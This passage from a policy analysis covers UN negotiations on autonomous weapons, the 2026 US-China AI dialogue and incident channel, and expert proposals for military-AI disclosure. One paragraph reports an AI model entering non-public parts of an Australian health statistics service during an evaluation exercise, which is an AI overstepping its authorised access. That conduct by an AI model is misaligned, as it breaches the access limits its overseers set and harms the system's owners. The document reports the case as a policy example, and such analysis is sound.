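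The British delegation made the best case for the exchange sentence. According to the UN transcript, it argued on 2 September that this was the most valuable part of the paragraph on legal reviews, because exchange could build international confidence in the standards states apply. The rest of the paragraph largely restated duties that many states already had. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" from the paragraph on incidents, and Ukraine said that the duty to investigate was not limited to a state's own jurisdiction. A speaker from Utrecht University suggested that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon had done. Each state would have kept its own logs, but without them it would have had nothing to show others after an accident.

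In den Bosch instead sought consensus with a new draft, which he presented the next morning. He said he had changed the paragraph on legal reviews to reflect states' differing obligations and reduced the paragraph on incidents to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the UN transcript. The new draft also dropped the paragraph containing the exception for training. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing law.

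American and Russian diplomats made further cuts behind closed doors on the last day, removing several safeguards, the Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. These safeguards included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of the Post's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours.

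Xinhua has an obvious interest in this story, but Austria's public account is similar. The following week, Austria told the other parties that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Pakistan had warned of this in March, recalling a night in 2023 when tired delegates deleted almost everything from an earlier report (UN transcript, March session).

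The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. It is unclear from the public transcripts whether the final text kept the sentence on exchanging information. The paragraph on legal reviews was still in the draft on the last evening, when, according to the UN transcript, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on certain understandings. One was that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This was an odd condition, because the draft's only sentence on exchange had made it voluntary.

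Complaints made a week later are weak evidence that the sentence on exchange remained. France said the report lacked reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission settings, technical details of testing, and accountability in practice, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but it did not mention exchange. The loss of reviews for modified weapons also matters for disclosure, since an update can make an earlier description false.

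### An offer to exchange practices

At the same meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their legal obligations for these weapons. It described this as a "confidence building and transparency measure" that would be valuable in itself. India wanted the group's next mandate to include an exchange of best practices and discussion of how states apply the agreed principles at home. Both proposals go further than the December sentence because they cover the law of war in general, and India's would also give the exchange a regular forum.

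Washington removed safeguards from the UN text one week and offered openness the next, and both moves fit the long-standing American position that existing law is enough. Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has several provisions similar to those removed. So the United States declined to promise other countries some of what it already required of its own forces, at a time when the Pentagon was rewriting the directive. A Chinese planner who reads both documents would conclude that these rules exist and that Washington wants to remain free to change them.

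Supporters of a treaty distrust exchange offered on these terms. Without an agreed standard, a state can describe any practice and call the description transparency. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing, and Panama suggested cutting the group to five days of meetings a year if it was only going to repeat itself. They would rather give up the forum than let it replace rules. This seems too harsh on the exchange. Any state could also accept the phrase "predictable and reliable", and the frigate's captain would learn more from a page on what A's vessels do when they lose contact than from that phrase. But the United States did not offer such a page either, since practice in applying the law mostly means procedures and training.

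### The Review Conference of November 2026

In November the parties to the convention met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, held every five years, to decide what the group should do next. Support for a treaty had grown. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that in August Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and that by the middle of the conference it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties.

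Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the talks, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

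Løvold, who plainly wants a treaty, describes the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, marking it as not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain the term. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The Russian head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

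The parties agreed that the group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether the instrument is binding only after the group has drafted it. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covered these weapons. China had asked in September for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and accounts of the final night do not list it among the countries that cut the text.

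The result is weaker than the majority wanted and slightly stronger than what came before. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for a set of elements of an instrument, and now they have asked it for the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

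Whether an agreement on autonomous weapons is legally binding matters more for disclosure than the verb it uses. Under the convention's binding protocol on landmines and booby traps, as amended in 1996, parties must report each year on, among other things, how they have taught the rules to their armed forces, what laws they have passed and how they meet the protocol's technical requirements. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. A protocol on autonomous weapons could include the same requirement. Under a voluntary agreement, states could at most be asked to report, and any of the three could block even that because the convention works by consensus.

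### Agreements outside the convention

Governments have also signed statements on military AI in general, including software that advises commanders and never fires anything.

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration isn't binding, but states that endorse it agree to publicly commit to its measures, which include legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch a system off. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. These subjects suit an exchange of practice, but neither China nor Russia takes part, so American officials have mostly been comparing practices with allies and friends.

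The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, drew wider support at first. At The Hague in 2023, China joined the United States and about 60 countries in endorsing a short call to action. The organisers had not invited Russia. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a longer Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, but China abstained, as CIGI reports. The Blueprint explicitly favoured confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practices between states. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed Pathways to Action, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. The United States and China did not sign it.

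| Document | States that joined | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |
| Expert group's report, Geneva, September 2026 | Adopted by consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

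The only document that all three rivals joined was one that each of them could have blocked. Signatures also fell from more than 60 to 35 as the summits moved from principles to practice, though the American absence probably had more to do with the change of government in Washington than with the wording.

The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, but it can't bind anyone on this subject. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked governments for their views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Secretary-General published the views in June 2025. Like the commentaries of 2020, they are public, but nobody checks them and there are no rules on what they must cover. A second resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's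 *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Had it attended, it could have described its own practice to most of the world's governments.

### Designing a wider exchange

A multilateral exchange would save effort because each state would fill in one common form a year. If the convention's 128 parties instead exchanged information in pairs, they would need 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 bilateral arrangements.

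Sending the same form to everyone would also make the documents less detailed, because a state would have to leave out anything it didn't want its most dangerous reader to know. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the upper limit on openness becomes the lowest of the limits for the individual readers. A might tell B what its patrol vessels do when they lose contact, because B's frigates meet them every week, but not want a third state with better jammers to know. A common form therefore suits the lower rungs of the ladder, such as the offices that approve a weapon, the changes that trigger a new legal review, and a telephone number for incidents. Information about how a particular vessel behaves is better shared only with the navies that meet it.

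Brazil has started with terminology. Its 2025 paper to the expert group, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, offers an engineering standard on ethical robotics as "a building block for confidence building measures". The standard, which the engineers' association IEEE issued in 2021, is an ontology, which defines terms and the relations between them so that people and computers can use them consistently. A similar standard for weapons would fix the meaning of "human approval". But vague terms suit some governments. China's narrow category of "unacceptable" weapons and America's "appropriate levels of human judgment" both leave room for interpretation that shared definitions would remove.

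Definitions are easier to exchange. In 2013 the OSCE states, including Russia and the United States, agreed on voluntary confidence-building measures for cyber security, where, as with military AI, the dangerous object is software. They had no common terminology, so each agreed, as a first step, to provide a list of its own terms with definitions. They also agreed to name contact points. A state can explain what it means by "human control" without accepting anyone else's meaning, and rivals would at least know where their definitions differ.

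Miotto's proposal to use the Vienna Document's contact points for accidents with AI-equipped systems would build on the same habits. But the existing system doesn't reach the two rivals Washington most wants to hear from, because China does not belong to the OSCE and Russia has stopped sending its yearly data. A similar system at the UN would at least include China. If voluntary measures attract some states that would refuse binding ones, as Puscas observed for UNIDIR, the UN system could start with willing states and let others join later.

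But voluntary exchange needs a deadline. The December sentence sets none, so B could learn nothing from A's silence. With a yearly deadline, B could learn something from it after a few rounds of reporting, as states did under the Vienna Document.

The UN's Register of Conventional Arms shows that voluntary reporting is promising but fragile. Since the early 1990s, governments have used it to report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons each year. China took part from the start but stopped in the late 1990s because the United States had listed American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing does not accept as a state. China objected to the listing of Taiwan, not to the accuracy of the figures or the danger of publishing them, and did not resume reporting until 2007.

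## What have the United States and China told each other about military AI?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and the two countries' presidents have discussed it at three meetings since. They have publicly promised several times to keep humans in control. Neither government has publicly said that it told the other which office approves AI weapons, how engineers test them, or what went wrong in an accident.

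| Date | Step | Principle affirmed | Fact about oversight made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | AI should be safe | None |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | "Strategic stability" in general | None known |
| About 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng meet in New York | None, only a proposal to exchange warnings | None |
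| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | AI stays under human control (Chinese account) | None |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Armed forces discuss crisis communication | Both sides should avoid miscalculation | None |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Armed forces discuss maritime safety | Existing encounter rules | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions (American account) | None |

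### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Diplomats and national security officials held the talks in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said that each side had explained its approach to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. China said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The officials may have told each other something useful about their procedures, but neither government published any details of that kind. No second round followed before Biden left office.

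Twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. China agreed to a version of this in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the American readout that Lonergan quotes, the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account included both points.

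The nuclear sentence covers only the last step, the decision to launch. If AI software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made that decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, committing the United States to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. China has published no comparable commitment.

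Almost any leader would probably also be willing to make the Lima statement, since even one who relied on automated warnings would want the final say. It should therefore have done little to reassure an American planner who was suspicious of China's nuclear forces. The statement was still useful as a precedent. China had suspended arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, and four months later it agreed to a joint sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

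### AI joins the trade talks

Under President Trump, economic officials took over the subject. His visit to Beijing in May 2026 was mostly about trade, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi has kept using. No known account of the summit mentions how either country supervises military AI.

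In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic relations with the United States, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each side would notify the other of future AI-related national security incidents. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman listed it after tariff cuts and a planned trade council.

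Xi was in Washington from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. Just after the visit, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due by or in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. The American version appeared in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday night, and the Chinese one followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

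| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in dates is trivial, but the names could affect what the channel covers. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. If American officials use it to mean all AI, the channel covers the steering software of a patrol vessel like A's. If they mean only the most advanced models, the channel probably doesn't cover that software, because few people would call it superintelligent.

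*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government evidently did not feel bound by this, since it kept writing "AI". The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

China's readout of the leaders' meeting included its own principle that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan thinks it echoes the 2024 nuclear statement. The new principle is broader because it covers all AI, but it is also vaguer. It does not specify any decision that a human must make, so an American official could not tell from it whether a Chinese drone needs permission to fire.

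### Was there a November exchange?

In an early report, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which is linked to Chinese state television, cited someone involved on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command ...". Such an exchange would at least concern oversight and would reach the fourth rung of the ladder, standards for testing. But the reference to release suggests that he meant commercial models, since navies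 do not release the software used on their destroyers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a readout of a separate November exchange. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may be counting the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Either way, there is no public evidence that anyone exchanged testing practices.

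### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added, "We didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

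The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a third wording from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

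These formulas would affect a system like Palisade, A's imaginary ship defence, very differently. If "any military decisions" includes each shot, and involvement means approval, A would have to give up supervised mode, in which the system fires by itself. The United States would have the same difficulty, since it does not promise human approval of every shot. Under the third formula, A could keep Palisade as it is, because an admiral has ordered the ship to sea. A state whose drones choose every target by themselves once an officer has launched the operation could also keep them as they are.

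If the agreement is read in the third sense, it gives a rival almost no information, because a careless state could make the statement truthfully. If careful and careless states are equally likely to make it, B's belief stays at 0.5, whereas the easily made declaration in the earlier example raised it to 0.54.

China's own readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not announce a military agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout uses the Chinese term for "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks. This doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because readouts are selective and Xi may have said more in the room. But the readout contains no new rule for Chinese commanders. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge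 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Xi, Trump and President Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, published in full by Xinhua (*Full text*, 2026), does not mention AI, although the three presidents could have extended the Lima statement to Russia with no obvious downside.

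### A channel without instructions

Bessent said in his New York speech that the incident channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as serious, who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

Suppose A's drone vessel ignores a stop command and nearly rams B's frigate. A would first have to decide whether a near miss that hurt nobody is serious. It would then have to reach the frigate's captain through whoever answers at B's end, perhaps a finance official, a diplomat or a naval officer. B might expect A to keep the other vessels of that class in port until A had found the fault, while A might think it had done its duty by calling. The 1963 hotline also had few instructions, but it connected two leaders who could order their forces to stop.

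The threshold is difficult for civilian models too. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have taken the intrusion for American espionage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one government could misread a technical event as an attack. An alert within hours might prevent this, but Washington could send one only if the company noticed what its model had done and reported it.

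People close to the Chinese negotiators seem to know about these gaps. 玉渊谭天 wrote that the two sides need to settle which events they must report, how quickly, what information they will share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It argued that without notifications, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

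That last point goes beyond crisis management, because accident reports are on the seventh of the nine rungs. The two governments have agreed in outline to exchange some of the more revealing facts about oversight before the easy ones, such as the names of the offices that approve a weapon. This is reasonable for an accident that could start a fight, because the state that had it also wants its rival to know about it. A state gains much less by reporting an accident its rival has not noticed.

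### How military is any of this?

Officials and commentators have mostly described incidents in which models escape control or break into computers. Bessent runs the Treasury, and He Lifeng deals with the United States mainly on trade. Lonergan's account of the American proposal refers to national security incidents, which could include military ones, but no public statement puts a naval or air force officer at either end of the channel.

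Separately from the AI channel, the two sides agreed during Xi's state visit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their armed forces, China's foreign ministry said, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman did not mention AI when he told reporters that the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, Global Times reported.

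From 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, officers of the two armed forces met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they reviewed how each side had followed the existing rules for encounters and agreed the agenda for a working group meeting in 2027. These officers would deal with a vessel like A's, but the report does not mention uncrewed vessels. On the public evidence, the officers who run the ships have not been discussing AI, and the mandate to discuss it belongs to other officials.

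Using economic officials has some advantages. Bessent has regular access to his Chinese counterpart, and both want to protect a trade truce, so neither has much reason to let the AI talks fail over a naval dispute. But a trade dispute could also harm the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the trade truce expires in January 2027.

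### The older military channels

The Shanghai talks go back to a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. A defence telephone line followed in 2008. In November 2014, when President Obama visited Beijing, the two defence ministries agreed two voluntary memoranda. The first lets each side notify the other of major military activities, and has annexes on announcing new security policies and strategies and on observing exercises. The second sets rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and, from 2015, between aircraft. These rules resemble those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement.

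The Pentagon could already use the notification memorandum to brief Chinese officers on a revised directive on autonomous weapons, and China could use it to explain its equivalent, if it has one. There is no public sign that either side has done so.

Uncrewed ships widen a gap in the encounter rules. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. A vessel with nobody aboard may not qualify, and rules written for warships may not bind whoever operates it. The rules are also written for ships with someone on the bridge to answer the radio. A captain facing A's drone vessel would need to know who is controlling it and how to reach that person, but the 2014 memorandum does not require A to provide either.

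American law also limits what the Pentagon can share. The defence authorisation act for 2000 bars it from exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a national security risk by exposing certain subjects, including nuclear operations, reconnaissance and "other advanced capabilities". An American officer could probably describe an approval process to Chinese colleagues, but lawyers would want to review anything about how a weapon behaves when it loses contact with its operators.

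### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and his staff called Chinese officials and got no answer. By then the two armed forces had been holding maritime safety meetings for almost three years.

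Direct telephone lines did not solve the problem. Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

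China has also suspended the regular meetings in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. They resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept up their yearly meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

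Chinese officials have reasons besides anger for suspending talks. They object to any patrols by American ships and aircraft near China's coast, and tend to see rules that make these patrols safer as encouraging the United States to send more. They would object to a channel for handling drone incidents for the same reason if most of the drones were American and the waters were near China. Suspending talks is also one of the few forms of protest that Washington notices and that do China little harm.

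This record would also make silence on the AI channel hard to interpret. An American official would not know whether China was hiding an attack, whether it was making a political protest, or whether the person on duty was waiting for permission to speak. Routine test calls would help with the last possibility, but neither government has announced any.

When China cut contacts with the United States over Taiwan in August 2022, it did not cut economic talks. In another dispute over Taiwan, the AI channel might therefore stay open after the military channels had closed. Officials from the Treasury and China's economic ministries could then be the only ones still talking, and they would have to ask their navies what a drone vessel was doing before they could explain it to the other side.

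## What do experts propose that the United States and China disclose to each other?

The two governments have agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for incidents, but have said little publicly about what they will tell each other. Researchers and former officials in both countries have made more specific suggestions, some years before the first official talks.

### An incidents agreement for machines

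In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive on autonomous weapons. The proposal drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships should mark themselves and how to treat captured crews. Those captains were often out of contact with their governments, like a drone vessel that has lost its link.

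Under such an agreement, one country would tell the other about plans to send autonomous vessels into disputed waters. Officers of the two navies would answer each other's questions about the vessels, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. They also described how rules can fail. Prize law in effect required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed the submarines to gunfire, and navies abandoned the rule in the First World War. Navies might also abandon a rule that drone vessels must stop and identify themselves when challenged, possibly within the first days of a war.

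The idea had some support in China, where Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the armed forces, had called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. He too cited the 1972 agreement. But there is no public sign that either government took up the proposal. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) urged both countries to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared measures. In May 2026 CNAS was still asking what should happen when one country's drone ship collides with another's.

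Other experts have since proposed parts of the agreement separately. Kahl, in his response to Sisson, suggests that the two countries notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share what they learned about safety. He also suggests that both promise to have a person authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one ship shadowing another.

### Red lines and a hotline

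In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the think tank Brookings published recommendations by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* came out of the unofficial (Track 2) dialogue it has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

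Jiang proposed that AI never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two countries could use the same words for very different amounts of autonomy.

Most of these are promises about conduct, but agreeing on the definition would involve disclosure, because each side would have to explain what its people do before a system acts. An earlier paper, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026), calls for disclosure more explicitly. It asks the two governments to compare how they define and maintain human control, and to share their practices in testing, backup systems and kill switches, as far as these can be "openly discussed".

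For accidents with uncrewed equipment, Jiang suggests a procedure like the one the UN's civil aviation agency sets for air crashes. There, one state leads the investigation, and other states with a stake, such as the one that built the aircraft, can send representatives. If state A's uncrewed vessel hit state B's frigate, A's engineers might attend B's inquiry. They would learn a good deal about the frigate, though B would learn even more about the vessel.

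In the unofficial dialogue, American and Chinese experts have already exchanged glossaries of AI terms. Each team wrote its own to show the other what it meant by each term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions. The armed forces may use these terms differently from the experts.

Sun goes further than Kahl in some respects. In the same exchange with Sisson, he proposes advance notice of deployments as well as exercises, reports after operations, and joint crisis simulations. He also wants armed forces to log AI errors by type and to track separately the ones that engineers cannot explain. He does not say that states should share those logs, which would reveal unfixed faults to a rival.

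### Regular meetings, test results and yearly reports

Lonergan's main argument is that the September agreement's dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce opacity and the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and that they come with no verification. She also notes that China sees AI partly as a threat to the security of the Communist Party. The two governments might therefore disagree about what counts as a security incident. For example, Beijing could want to be warned about a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material, but Washington would not think to report it.

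In the week of Xi's visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments needed "a habit of talking". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, set procedures for warning each other, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups. Existing military channels, including the maritime safety talks, would deal with AI in the physical world, so maritime specialists would handle a case like A's vessel.

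Godek and Elmgren modelled this structure on the maritime talks. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both find it useful. But China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 even though they had been held regularly.

In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Lawfare, 2024), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues suggest that states exchange the results of red teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, and of evaluations, which measure its performance on set tasks. States could also hold private sessions in which foreign participants watch a model respond without learning how its developers built it. Later, if they trusted each other enough, they could swap the prompts their testers used.

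Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that these tests give only a partial view, because nobody can try everything a large model might do. They proposed the exchange for signatories of the American Political Declaration, a group that does not include China. Test results are near the top of the ladder of disclosures, and the United States would probably hesitate to share some of them even with allies.

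*Trust by Design* (Marijan 2025), a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for mutual declarations of principles, incident notices and joint verification, especially between the United States and China. It also proposes that all states send an international registry yearly reports on their military AI, covering doctrine, types of system, safety measures and near misses. Neutral bodies such as the Red Cross could hold and assess the reports.

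Marijan also wants states to say more about how quickly their operators decide. She cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended. Disclosing this figure would reveal nothing about radar range, unlike disclosing the decision time for a ship's missile defences, so a state has less excuse for hiding it.

### The proposals compared

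Several of these papers do not name an office that would make the disclosure, so the table gives the most likely one. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that covers AI, while in Washington responsibility is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others.

| Proposal | What each state would disclose | Who would disclose it | What secret it risks | How the other could check | Has either government taken it up? |
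|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (CNAS, 2021) | Deployments in disputed areas, and how the systems behave there | Navies and air forces | Patrol plans and weak spots | By watching the systems | No public sign of it |
| Human control of cyberattacks, with a shared definition (Brookings) | What people do before a system acts | Arms control and defence officials | Which networks serve nuclear command | Hardly at all before an incident | Neither has publicly endorsed it |
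| Incident channel, as analysed by Lonergan | AI-related security incidents | Economic officials, so far | Accidents the rival had missed | With its own intelligence | Agreed in outline |
| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren, Kelly and colleagues) | Definitions, risks and lessons from incidents | Technical, military and company specialists | Faults not yet fixed | By comparing accounts over time | A dialogue exists, without this structure |
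| Exchange of test results (Shoker and colleagues) | What testers found | Government testing institutes and AI companies | Performance and known weaknesses | At a joint test | Bessent planned to discuss testing practices, not results |
| Declarations and yearly reports (Marijan) | Principles, doctrine, system types and near misses | Defence ministries | Plans for new weapons | Neutral bodies could assess the reports | Leaders have made general statements, but there are no reports |

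### Fifteen minutes in a warning centre

The experts behind the Brookings proposals fear that one country's AI system could interfere with the other's nuclear command network and leave that government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. In Jiang's version, as AsiaOne describes it, one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack.

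Suppose A uses an AI program to defend its military networks. The program follows an intruder onto a server belonging to a commercial satellite company and shuts the server down. B's nuclear early-warning centre receives some of its data through that server. Suppose also that A and B had already exchanged four things of the kind the experts propose:

- a rule that only a person may order a cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems
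- a test finding that A's program sometimes chases intruders onto other people's machines, and that its operators can stop it within five minutes
- agreed terms for different kinds of incident
- a telephone number for each duty desk, with a code phrase to show that the caller is not a faked voice

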